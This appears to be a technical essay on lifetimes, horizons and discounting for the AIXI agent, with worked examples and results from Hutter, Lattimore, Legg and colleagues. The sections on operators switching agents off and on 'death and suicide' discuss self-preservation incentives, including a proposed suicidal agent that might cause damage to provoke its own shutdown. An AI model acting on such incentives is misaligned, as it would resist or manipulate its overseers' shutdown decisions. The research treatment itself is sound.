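In some environments the agent acts the same way for every lifetime m. Hutter's main example is sequence prediction, where the agent predicts the next bit of a sequence in each cycle and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The prediction doesn't affect the sequence. It doesn't affect what the agent learns either, because the reward reveals the true bit in both cases. For example, an agent that predicted 0 and got a reward of 0 knows that the bit was 1. The expected reward from later cycles is therefore the same whichever bit the agent predicts now, so it should choose the more probable one.

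Hutter proves this for AImu. AIXI doesn't know at the start that its predictions don't affect the sequence, and the mixture ξ includes environments in which they do. Hutter expects AIXI to come close to ordinary sequence prediction, but he bounds its errors only for $m_k = k$, where it maximizes only the next reward. He calls the analysis of longer horizons a challenge for the future.

A second class consists of environments made up of independent episodes, such as a series of chess games of fixed length. Independence means that the probabilities of the percepts in one episode don't depend on anything that happened in another. Let t be the last cycle of the current episode, and let m be t or later. The value of the agent's position then splits into two parts:

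$$V^*_{k,m} = V^*_{k,t} + V^*_{t+1,m}$$

The first part is the best expected reward from the rest of this episode, and the second is the best expected reward from all later ones. Nothing the agent does now can change the second part, so it adds the same constant to the value of every action and doesn't affect which one is best. The agent therefore acts as if its life ended with the episode, and any m beyond t gives the same action. If no episode is longer than h cycles, an agent that looks at least h cycles ahead always sees to the end of the current one.

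With a fixed lifetime, the argument can fail in the last episode. If every chess game takes 40 cycles, a lifetime of m = 1,000 cycles covers exactly 25 games. With m = 1,010, the agent also plays the first ten moves of a 26th game, but it has no reason to play them well because the result comes after its last counted cycle.

The argument also holds only if the lengths of the games don't depend on the agent's moves. If a new game starts whenever the last one ends, the number of games that fit into a lifetime depends on how quickly the agent finishes them. Hutter notes that the stronger player then wants short games, to fit in more wins, while the weaker player prolongs them to lose fewer. The stronger player may even prefer a quick draw to a slow win. If it normally wins in 20 moves, but now has to choose between a win in 40 moves and a draw in two, the draw is better with 42 moves left because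 it leaves time for two wins. With 41 moves left, both options lead to one win. The action therefore depends on m even when m is far beyond the end of the current game. Hutter expects that a horizon much longer than the average game will capture most of this effect in practice.

### Forecast horizons

In operations research, the point beyond which a later end date stops mattering is called the *minimum forecast horizon*. *How long is long enough?* (2024) studies the scheduling of energy storage, where an operator uses a price forecast to decide when to store and release energy. The operator plans over a long period but commits only to the first decisions, for instance the first 24. The planning period is a *forecast horizon* if those decisions are also optimal in the problem with no end date, whatever prices turn out to be after the planning period. Any longer planning period is then a forecast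 horizon too, and the minimum forecast horizon is the shortest one.

In the exploration example with p = 0.1, looking 10 cycles ahead is enough to determine the first action. Against tit-for-tat, two rounds are enough. For independent episodes, looking to the end of the current episode is always enough. But in the choice between a steady income and the stream of ever longer runs of 1s and 0s, no forecast horizon exists, because the better option keeps changing as m grows.

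Discounting gives one condition under which a forecast horizon exists. Let no reward exceed κ, and let a reward t cycles away count $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, with γ below 1. Everything from τ cycles ahead onward is then worth at most

$$\frac{\kappa\,\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound shrinks to zero as τ grows. If one action is strictly better than all others in the endless problem, the bound eventually falls below the difference in value between that action and the next best. For any larger τ, the end date can't change the choice. The condition fails only when two or more actions are tied for best.

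An operator who doesn't know the size of the lead can settle for a plan that is nearly optimal. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) gives a formula for how far ahead the planner must look to lose no more than a chosen amount ε, and notes that this distance can grow quickly as γ rises or ε falls. Under the bound above, with κ = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, everything from 44 cycles ahead onward is negligible if γ = 0.9, but if γ = 0.99 this is true only from 688 cycles ahead. The paper also criticizes such formulas for using nothing about the problem except the largest possible cost in one stage, and so it develops a version in which the distance depends on the current state.

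This argument doesn't apply to an agent with a fixed lifetime, because such an agent gives full weight to every reward up to cycle m. Its first action can also stop changing as m grows without being optimal for the endless problem. In the work-and-holiday environment, the action in each cycle settles on work as m grows, but working forever earns nothing. The definition from operations research excludes this case by requiring the first decisions to belong to an optimal plan for the endless problem.

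### Learning with a long horizon

All of these effects occur even when the agent knows its environment. Hutter also objects that his proof about ξ doesn't cover long horizons, but that objection concerns learning and applies to both fixed and infinite lifetimes.

Hutter proved that the expected squared differences between ξ and μ, summed over all cycles, are at most a constant plus about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Because this sum is finite, the errors in predicting the next percept must shrink to zero. The errors in predicting several cycles ahead must also shrink to zero, as long as the number of cycles ahead stays bounded.

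Long predictions are harder because errors multiply. If ξ assigns each correct percept a probability of 0.99 where the true probability is 1, it assigns a string of 10 correct percepts a probability of 0.90 and a string of 1,000 a probability of 0.00004. Hutter therefore requires the agent's age k to be much greater than its horizon $h_k$, and he says a fixed lifetime never meets this condition.

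"Never" is slightly too strong, since the horizon under a fixed lifetime shrinks as the agent ages. With m = 1,000, the agent's age is at least ten times its horizon from cycle 910 onward. But by then the agent has made nine tenths of its decisions, including all the early ones that a long plan depends on.

Hutter replies, as he does for an infinite lifetime, that a long horizon may do harm only before some cycle $k_0$. This reply relies on the claim that distant errors lose their influence. In the short version of the paper, Hutter says this claim can be proved when episodes are independent, but he only supposes it for other environments. His 2003 article no longer mentions the objection or the reply.

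The reply is weaker than it sounds, because a finite number of cycles may still be longer than the agent's life. A few bad actions can also do permanent damage, as in Hutter's example of heaven and hell. For an agent that can recover from its mistakes, losing the cycles before $k_0$ may well be acceptable, as Hutter says. He also points out that the convergence result covers only the actions the agent takes, while expectimax has to compare them with actions the agent has never tried.

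### Large and simple

Hutter's candidate for a large and simple lifetime, $2^{2^{16}}$, is simple in the sense that a short program can print it.

He doesn't explain directly why m should be simple, but he gives a reason when he considers a horizon that is a multiple β of the agent's age. He insists that β be a small constant, because otherwise the theory would contain a number that someone has to justify. The same reasoning applies to m. The number $2^{2^{16}}$ takes only a few symbols to write. An arbitrary number of about that size has some 65,536 binary digits, and the designer would have to justify each of them.

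A designer who could choose any m could also use it to steer the agent covertly. The agent's choice between the steady income and the stream with ever longer runs already depends on m. With thousands of digits to set freely, the designer could fix many such choices at once, even though the agent is supposed to have no bias toward any environment. A simple m leaves much less room for this.

Simplicity can also help the agent learn. In one of Hutter's versions of function minimization, the weight on each result rises exponentially toward the final cycle T. AIXI has to learn this weighting from its rewards, which Hutter expects to be easy if short programs can print both T and the rate of increase.

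It is less clear whether a very large m is safe. Hutter wrote in 2006 that for every horizon there is a task that needs a larger one. But a lifetime far beyond the time the machine will actually run can also do harm. Suppose the exploration example had billions of untested actions, each with an independent chance of $2^{-40}$ of giving a reward of 1 forever. An agent with $m = 2^{2^{16}}$ would try a new one in every cycle, since a success would bring reward for the rest of that lifetime. If the machine runs for $2^{32}$ cycles, Hutter's estimate of a realistic lifetime, the chance that it ever finds a good action is about 1 in 256. Otherwise it ends its life with no reward. An agent with $m = 2^{32}$ would have stayed with the familiar action and received a total reward of about 2.1 billion.

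Hutter left open whether the choice of a large, simple m is marginal or central. It is plausibly marginal when tasks are short and independent. It is more likely to be central when the agent has to invest now for a much later reward, because how much it should invest depends on how long it will have to benefit.

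## When the lifetime is unknown

Designers rarely know when an agent will stop. The power supply may fail at an unpredictable cycle regardless of what the agent does, or the people running the agent may switch it off because they dislike its work. A discount sequence can represent only the power failure, because the agent can't influence when that happens.

### A random end

Let M be the last cycle before the power fails, a random number that is independent of everything the agent does and observes. The agent collects the reward $r_k$ only if M is at least k, so its expected total reward is

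$$\mathbb{E}[r_1 + \ldots + r_M] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(M \ge k)\;\mathbb{E}[r_k]$$

where $r_k$ on the right is the reward the agent gets in cycle k if it is still running. This is a discounted sum with weights $\gamma_k = P(M \ge k)$, so a belief about the lifetime is a discount sequence. It also works the other way round. Any sequence of weights that starts at 1, never rises and shrinks to zero corresponds to a belief about the lifetime, in which cycle k is the last with probability $\gamma_k - \gamma_{k+1}$.

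The sum of these weights is the expected lifetime, which must be finite. If $P(M \ge k) = 1/k$, the agent eventually stops with probability 1, but its expected lifetime is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite. If it receives a reward of 1 per cycle, its expected total reward is also infinite.

In the work-and-holiday environment, s cycles of work earn s² cycles of paid holiday. If the machine is equally likely to stop after cycle 110 or cycle 10,100, the weights are 1 through cycle 110 and ½ from cycle 111 through cycle 10,100. They add up to the expected lifetime of 5,105 cycles.

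| Plan | Reward if M = 110 | Reward if M = 10,100 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work 10, rest 100, work 100, rest 9,890 | 100 | 9,990 | 5,045 |
| Work 100, rest 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,005 |
| Work 71, rest 5,034, then work | 39 | 5,034 | 2,536.5 |

An agent with a fixed lifetime of 5,105 cycles would follow the last plan if it broke ties in favor of work, but that plan earns only about half as much as the others. So the designer can't replace an uncertain lifetime with its average. Under the first plan, the agent takes a short holiday early in case the machine stops at cycle 110, and it loses only 10 rewards if the machine keeps running.

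If the machine survives each cycle with the same probability γ, then $P(M \ge k) = \gamma^{k-1}$. These are geometric weights, and the expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 cycles for γ = 0.99. Hutter motivates geometric discounting this way but objects that it introduces a new arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ).

Surviving doesn't give the agent a reason to change its plan. For an agent that has reached cycle j, the chance of reaching a later cycle k is

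$$P(M \ge k \mid M \ge j) = \frac{P(M \ge k)}{P(M \ge j)}$$

The denominator is the same for every k, so all the remaining weights grow by the same factor, and the best plan is still best. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this uniform scaling is the condition for time consistency.

The agent may still learn a lot from having survived. Suppose its survival chance per cycle is either 0.9 or 0.99, and it initially considers both equally likely. By cycle 50, the probability it assigns to 0.9 has dropped from 50% to 0.9%, and it expects a much longer remaining lifetime than it did at the start. But the original weights, $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.9^{k-1} + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.99^{k-1}$, already include this inference, so the plan stays the same.

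### Cooperating when any round could be the last

An agent that knows the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates with a tit-for-tat player until that round and then defects. Suppose instead that the agent is in round 10 and that another round follows with probability q. Defecting now gains 2 points. If the game continues, the opponent retaliates, which costs the agent 3 points if it would otherwise have cooperated in round 11. Defecting is therefore better if 2 > 3q, or

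$$q < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If round 11 were certain to be the last, the agent would defect there anyway, so retaliation would cost it 4 points and the threshold would be ½. Whatever the agent believes about later rounds, the cost lies between 3 and 4 points. So when the opponent is about to cooperate, the agent cooperates if q is above ⅔ and defects if q is below ½.

If the chance of surviving each round is constant and at least ⅔, the agent never gains by defecting, and the end effect disappears. This is true even at ⅔, where the game lasts only three rounds on average.

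With a constant survival chance of ½, the agent does best by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns about 6.7 points on average, compared with 6 for always cooperating or always defecting. The end effect can return for a machine that wears out, because its survival chance falls with age and may drop below ½.

### Survival beliefs in economics

Economists face the same problem when they model how people save for a life of unknown length. Menahem Yaari wrote about uncertain lifetimes and life insurance in 1965, and H. Stuart Burness applied work on consistent planning to uncertain lifetimes in 1976. *Non-stationary additive utility and time consistency* (Drouhin, 2020) cites both papers.

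Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, describe a model in which a person's weight on a future period is the product of two factors, pure impatience and the person's belief that they will survive until then. If impatience is geometric and the survival beliefs are ordinary probabilities, people have no reason to abandon their plans later. But they can have a reason if the beliefs are *non-additive*, meaning that the degrees of belief in surviving and in dying need not add up to 1.

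For example, suppose the true survival chance is 0.9 per cycle, but a cautious agent halves every probability that isn't 0 or 1. It gives survival to the next cycle a weight of 0.45 and death a weight of 0.05, and leaves the rest unassigned. In cycle 1, it can plan to take either a reward of 1 in cycle 2 or a reward of 1.5 in cycle 3. The first is worth 0.45 and the second ½ × 0.81 × 1.5 = 0.61, so it plans to wait. In cycle 2, the reward of 1 is certain, while the later one is worth only 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.68. The agent now takes the smaller reward, although it has learned only that it survived, which it had assumed when planning.

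Ordinary probabilities avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose them, so an arbitrary belief about m replaces an arbitrary value of m. For a particular machine, the designer might base the belief on failure records, but no such records exist for an agent meant for every computable environment. The agent also can't update the probabilities on evidence. If it reads a notice in cycle 20 that its power will be cut after cycle 50, it continues to plan with the probabilities it was given at the start.

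### When the end depends on the agent

According to Hutter, the lifetime is usually unknown because people often decide how long to run an agent by looking at the quality of its outputs. He concludes that the agent shouldn't delay good outputs for long if the gain is marginal, and he suggests damping future rewards. Damping makes the agent deliver sooner, but the weights on future rewards don't depend on the quality of its outputs.

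Suppose an agent can act carefully or greedily in each cycle. The careful action gives a reward of 0.5, and the operator then lets the agent continue with probability 0.99. The greedy action gives a reward of 1, but the agent continues with probability only 0.9. On average, an agent that is always careful runs for 100 cycles and collects a total reward of 50, while one that is always greedy runs for 10 cycles and collects 10.

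No discount sequence can represent this, because the same sequence would have to shrink by 1% per cycle for a careful agent and by 10% for a greedy one. If the designer leaves the operator out of the environment and discounts the rewards instead, the greedy action has the higher value under any weights because it gives twice as much reward in every cycle.

The operator's decision therefore has to be part of the environment. Hutter's definition allows this, because the probability of a percept may depend on the whole history. After the switch-off, the environment can return a reward of 0 in every cycle. The agent can then take into account how its actions affect the operator, and can respond to the notice about the power cut.

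But this doesn't remove the need for a horizon. If some policy keeps the operator satisfied forever, its total reward may again be infinite.

### Environments with a bounded total reward

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoided infinite totals by restricting the environments. They wanted to measure an agent's intelligence by its average performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones, so they needed a way to score an agent in a single environment.

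Legg and Hutter give an example of how the horizon can determine which agent scores higher. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 cycles the first has about 900 and the second has 936. A discount factor would settle the comparison, but they wanted a single definition of intelligence rather than a different one for every value of a free parameter.

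So they drop discounting and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then its expected total reward, and the intelligence of the policy is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}, \qquad V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r_k\right] \le 1$$

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The formula has no lifetime or discount factor. Legg and Hutter say that the rewards have "the temporal preference already factored in", and they acknowledge that this requires an additional condition on the environments.

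In one of their example environments, the time preference is built into the rewards, which halve with each cycle. An agent at a playground slide gets a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ for resting at the bottom in cycle k. It can also climb the slide for no reward and slide down in the next cycle, which earns $2^{-k}$ if that is cycle k. Climbing in cycle 1 and sliding in cycle 2 earns 1/4, while resting in both cycles earns only 3/64, so the agent should climb.

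If the rewards shrink by a factor of 100 per cycle instead of 2, climbing and sliding gives 1/10,000, while resting in the first cycle alone gives 1/1,600, so the agent should rest. Both versions satisfy the bound. The agent doesn't discount in either, but whoever writes the environment has decided how patient it should be. The intelligence measure includes both and weights them by simplicity, so it averages over many time preferences instead of using just one.

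The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* objects that bounding total reward "does not reflect reality" and may be an infinitely important restriction.

Legg and Hutter anticipate the objection that the universe need not satisfy such a bound on rewards. They answer that the universe doesn't contain rewards. In a more accurate model, a separate goal system would observe the environment and issue rewards, and the bound would be a property of that system. They treat the goal system as part of the environment only for simplicity.

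This is a good answer to the objection that the bound makes a false claim about physics. But Legg and Hutter also suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to enforce the bound, which brings back the choice they wanted to avoid.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists, since an environment can offer a single reward that grows with every cycle the agent waits but always stays below 1. This matters more for AIXI, whose definition requires a best policy, than for Legg and Hutter, who only need to score a given one.

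### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mixture ξ already contains hypotheses in which the interaction ends, because some of its programs print percepts for a while and then compute forever without printing another. Suppose that at some point half the remaining weight belongs to programs that print percept A next, a quarter to programs that print B, and a quarter to programs that print nothing more. The probabilities of A and B then sum to only ¾, which makes ξ a *semimeasure*, a distribution whose probabilities may sum to less than 1. No algorithm can remove all the programs that get stuck, because that would require solving the halting problem.

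Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing quarter as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. For any environment ν, they define the probability of death in cycle t as

$$L_\nu(ae_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid ae_{<t}a_t)$$

An agent chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so it can't act again if no percept arrives. Since L depends on the history and the current action, it can represent an operator who switches off greedy agents more often than careful ones.

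If L is always 1 − γ, the agent receives the percept of cycle k with probability $\gamma^k$, so the undiscounted expected reward has geometric weights. A random end that the agent can't influence is therefore a special case of this definition.

Martin and colleagues prove that death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where every reward is 0. They add a new "death percept" with reward 0, give it the missing probability, and let it repeat forever once it occurs. The probabilities now add to 1, and every policy keeps its value. The agent therefore treats death as worth 0, although nobody explicitly assigned it that value.

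As a result, whether AImu avoids death can depend on the sign of its rewards. Suppose that in a known environment one action leads to certain death and another has a nonzero value. If all rewards are nonnegative, AImu never takes the deadly action. If all rewards are negative, it always takes a deadly action when one is available, because death has value 0, which is then the best value it can get.

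With a fixed lifetime, adding a constant c to every reward doesn't affect behavior, because it raises the value of every policy by the same amount. When the lifetime M depends on the policy π, the new expected total is

$$V^{\pi} + c\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[M]$$

The zero point of the reward scale determines how much the agent values staying switched on, because policies that keep the agent running for longer gain more from a positive c and lose more from a negative one. In the example with the operator, the careful policy is worth 50 + 100c and the greedy policy 10 + 10c. If the designer subtracts 0.4 from every reward, the careful policy is still worth more, at 10 against 6. If the designer subtracts 0.5, the careful policy is worth 0 and the greedy policy 5.

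Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable of it, and no one would have to specify a shutdown condition. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. It might, for instance, cause a lot of damage to provoke its operators into switching it off.

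### What survivors learn

AImu knows the true risk of death, but AIXI has to estimate it, and it can learn only from histories in which it survived. For a risky environment μ, let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be the same environment with each set of percept probabilities scaled up to sum to 1, so that the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a cycle with a 10% risk of death, the weight of μ relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is multiplied by 0.9. After 50 such cycles, it has been multiplied by about 1/194. Even if AIXI had initially given the risky environment 100 times the weight of the safe one, it would now consider the safe one almost twice as likely.

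Only the agent's death could favor μ over $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, and the agent learns nothing from that. If 1,000 copies of the agent enter this environment, about five will still be running after 50 cycles. Each will be more confident than at the start that it is safe, although its risk of dying in the next cycle is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that for any computable risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its immediate risk of death goes to zero along the history it experiences.

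The estimate can remain high for actions the agent doesn't take. In one example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps sees the same things whether jumping is fatal or harmless, so its experience doesn't favor either hypothesis. They conclude that AIXI becomes sure it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

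The missing probability can't replace the discount sequence by letting AIXI estimate its own lifetime, because the expected lifetime under ξ is infinite. ξ gives some weight to environments in which the agent never dies, and the agent's probability of surviving to cycle k can't fall below that weight. Martin and colleagues therefore keep a discount sequence in their definition of value.

### Ignorance instead of death

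Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that stops printing may be a predictor that has nothing more to predict, while the world continues. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The agent considers every way of distributing it among possible continuations and values a policy by the worst of these. This value is a *Choquet integral*, a form of expected value that also works when probabilities aren't additive. Economists use it to model people with non-additive beliefs about survival.

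If rewards are nonnegative and can be 0, the worst continuation is an endless series of zeros. The value is then the same as if the agent had died, so the two interpretations lead to the same behavior.

They can differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability ½ before the reward arrives. The weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth ⅔. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 1 + ⅓ = 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

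Under the worst-case rule, the agent's choice also no longer depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If the designer subtracts a constant from every possible reward, the rewards in the worst continuation fall by the same constant. With fixed discount weights, the value of every policy then falls by the same amount, so the agent's choice doesn't change, and negative rewards no longer make missing probability attractive.

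However, the rule gives the wrong answer if the agent can die and its designer values the time after death at 0. The designer would then have to include death in the environment as a percept with reward 0. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking instead for a principled way to scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, which would remove the agent's estimate of its own death.

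## Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

An agent with a receding horizon always plans for the next h cycles, so it needs no belief about its lifetime. In each cycle it takes the first action of its best plan and discards the rest. It then makes a new plan of the same length, which ends one cycle later.

The search stays the same size however long the agent runs. With two actions and two percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of possible futures by four, so a window of 10 cycles contains about a million. An agent at the start of a fixed lifetime of 100 cycles has to consider about $10^{60}$. A bounded window also helps with learning, because the mixture ξ's predictions over the whole window converge to the true ones. Hutter writes in his first paper on AIXI that this makes him confident that AIXI's actions could converge to AImu's, at least when the horizon is bounded.

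The agent also shows no end effect, because its horizon moves forward one step each cycle. Suppose it plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with h = 2 against a tit-for-tat player who is about to cooperate. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting in both earns 5 + 1 = 6. So the agent cooperates and plans to defect in the next round. When that round comes, it faces the same calculation and cooperates again, so it never defects.

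The agent even does well in the work-and-holiday environment, where s cycles of work earn s² cycles of holiday. With h = 110, it starts out planning to work for 10 cycles and rest for 100. After those 10 cycles of work, its window reaches 10 cycles further, so it works for one more. That earns 121 cycles of holiday, which is longer than the window, so it rests for all of them and then starts again. Its average reward is 121/132, or about 0.92 per cycle.

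In both environments the agent abandons its original plan and does well anyway. In other environments the same habit is ruinous.

### A reward that grows while the agent waits

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the agent can collect a single reward in a cycle of its choice. The reward is k/(k + 1) if the agent collects it in cycle k, so it starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. All other rewards are 0, and the agent knows all this from the start.

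With h = 2, the agent compares collecting now with collecting in the next cycle:

| Cycle | Plan from the cycle before | Reward for collecting now | Reward for collecting next cycle | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 2/3 | wait |
| 2 | collect | 2/3 | 3/4 | wait |
| 3 | collect | 3/4 | 4/5 | wait |
| 4 | collect | 4/5 | 5/6 | wait |

The agent first abandons its plan at the start of cycle 2. It has learned nothing new, and the 2/3 it had planned to collect in that cycle is available. But its window now includes cycle 3, and the 3/4 available there, which it ignored in cycle 1, now counts in full, so it waits. The same thing happens in every later cycle, and the agent never collects anything.

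A longer window doesn't help. For any h of 2 or more, the best plan is always to collect in the last cycle of the window, so the agent keeps postponing and never collects. An agent with h = 1,000 initially plans to collect 1,000/1,001 but ends up with 0, while an agent with h = 1 collects 1/2 immediately.

An agent with a fixed lifetime of 10 also plans in cycle 1 to wait as long as it can. But the last cycle it counts is always cycle 10, so when it gets there, it gains nothing by waiting longer and collects 10/11.

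The third agent discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9. Seen from cycle 1, collecting in cycles 1 to 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, and the value keeps falling after that, so the agent plans to collect in cycle 3. In cycle 3, collecting is worth 0.75 and waiting one more cycle is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it collects the 3/4 as planned. A more patient agent with γ = 0.999 waits until cycle 31 and collects 31/32.

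### Which weights keep an agent to its plan

Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent in cycle k gives to the reward of cycle t. In these terms, Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency is that for every k there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

An agent that meets the condition keeps to its plan, because rescaling all the weights doesn't change which plan is best. To prove the converse, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which an agent that violates the condition changes its plan. Suppose the two lists give positive weight to cycle $t_1$ and to a later cycle $t_2$, but in different proportions. In cycle k the agent must choose between a reward of r in cycle $t_1$ and a reward of 1 in cycle $t_2$. It prefers the earlier reward if r is larger than the weight of $t_2$ divided by the weight of $t_1$.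 If r is halfway between the two lists' ratios, the agent plans in cycle 1 to take one reward but takes the other in cycle k. If only one list gives some cycle a weight of 0, offering a reward in that cycle is enough, since the agent cares about the reward at one time and is indifferent to it at the other.

A fixed lifetime satisfies the condition with $\alpha_k = 1$. With a receding horizon of h = 2, the agent in cycle 1 gives the rewards from cycle 1 onward weights of 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, so those from cycle 2 onward get 1, 0, 0. In cycle 2, it gives those same rewards weights of 1, 1, 0. The weight on cycle 3 has changed from 0 to 1, and no multiple of 0 is 1, so the condition fails. The agent may then abandon its plan for the reward in cycle 3.

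A receding horizon is one example of weights that slide along with the agent, so that a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. Lattimore and Hutter derive from their theorem that sliding weights are time-consistent only if they are geometric. Time-consistency requires every weight to change by the same factor when the agent moves forward one step, and only geometric weights do that. The economist Robert Strotz proved the corresponding result for continuous time in 1955.

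Small violations of time consistency do limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter measure how much the weights change from one cycle to the next by summing the absolute differences over all future cycles. They then add up these changes until the rewards that counted in cycle 1 have run out. The total is an upper limit on what the agent loses by changing its mind, judged by its weights in cycle 1, so rounding errors in a discount sequence are harmless.

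This result doesn't help with a plain receding horizon. Each move of the window raises one weight from 0 to 1, so after h moves the limit on the loss is h, which is the most the agent could have earned in its first window if no reward exceeds 1. The result is much more useful for an agent that discounts its rewards and cuts the sum off after N cycles to save computation, because each move of the window then adds only a small weight. With γ = 0.9 and N = 50, the loss is less than 0.06 out of a possible total of almost 10. In the example of the growing reward, this agent collects 3/4 in cycle 3 even with N = 2.

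### An agent that expects to change its mind

An agent that knows how its weights will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent in each cycle as a separate player in a game, who chooses one action and judges the outcome by that cycle's weights. A policy is a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if no player, at any history, can do better by changing only its own action. They prove that such a policy exists whenever the weights have a finite sum.

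With h = 2, the growing reward has exactly two equilibria. In one, the agent collects in even cycles and waits in odd ones. A player in an odd cycle waits because its window includes the next cycle, when the next player will collect a larger reward. A player in an even cycle collects because the next player would wait, and the reward would then come after its window ends. The agent gets 2/3 in cycle 2. In the other equilibrium, odd and even are swapped, and the agent gets 1/2 in cycle 1.

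Either is better than waiting forever. With a window of 10 cycles there are ten equilibria, and in the best one the agent collects 10/11 in cycle 10, as much as an agent with a fixed lifetime of 10. But there has to be some way to select one of the ten. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

The agent's search is also no longer bounded. To predict what it will do in the next cycle, the agent has to consider a window that ends one cycle later, and that prediction depends on the window after that. Lattimore and Hutter's existence proof stops the regress by setting all rewards after some cycle t to 0, working backward from there, and then letting t grow. With the growing reward and h = 2, an even t leads to the equilibrium in which the agent collects in even cycles and an odd t leads to the other equilibrium, so the agent's behavior again depends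 on an arbitrary last cycle.

### A window that grows with age

Letting the window grow quickly may not avoid these problems. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), warns in a footnote that a choice like $m_k = k^2$ can lead to very poor performance. He gives no example and refers to his first paper on AIXI. That paper doesn't discuss this choice, but its work-and-holiday environment shows what can go wrong.

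Suppose the agent has worked for nine cycles, earning 81 cycles of holiday, and is now in cycle 10. It counts rewards up to cycle 100, which leaves 91 cycles including the current one. If it takes its holiday now, 10 cycles remain afterwards, and its best plan for them is to work for 3 and rest for 7, for a total reward of 88. If it works for a tenth cycle instead, it earns 100 cycles of holiday and gets a reward in all 90 remaining cycles, so it chooses to work.

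The same is true in every cycle. After k − 1 cycles of work the agent has earned (k − 1)² cycles of holiday, but its window contains k² − k + 1 cycles, k more than that. One more cycle of work covers the gap. From cycle 3 onward, earning the missing holiday later takes at least two cycles without reward. (In cycles 1 and 2 the options tie, and Hutter's rule breaks ties in favor of work.) The agent therefore works forever and never receives a reward. With a fixed window of 110 it could stop after 11 cycles, because the holiday it had earned was then longer than the window. With $m_k = k^2$ the window grows too quickly for the earned holiday to exceed it.

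Such a window is also bad for learning. Hutter's argument for trusting ξ requires the agent's age to be much greater than its horizon, but in cycle 100 the agent looks 9,901 cycles ahead with 99 cycles of experience.

An agent can look far ahead and still be time-consistent. Hutter lists a discount sequence that allows this, with an effective horizon that also grows roughly as k².

### Fixed-depth search in practice

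Game programs have long searched to a fixed depth, and Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that serious failures of this kind seem rare in these programs. They presume that most strategic games don't have rewards like those in their example. A chess win isn't worth more if it comes later. In a series of independent games, a planning window as long as the longest game does no harm.

Chess has a mild version of the problem. A program that scores all wins equally may find a checkmate but keep postponing it, because a later mate scores just as well. Programmers usually prevent this by scoring a quick mate above a slow one, which works like a small discount.

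The first practical approximation of AIXI also used a receding horizon. Joel Veness and four colleagues, including Hutter, describe it in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*. In theory, they write, the agent could start with its maximum lifespan and always plan for what remains of it. Because that was computationally infeasible, they used as large a fixed window as their computing resources allowed. The agent samples futures from its learned model, typically 500 per decision, instead of examining every possible future in the window, and concentrates on actions that have looked good so far.

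Veness and colleagues set the window separately for each test domain to balance performance against computing time. The table lists these windows, the experience the agent needed to play nearly optimally, and the average reward it then earned.

| Domain | Window h | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 10 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 1.28 |
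| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

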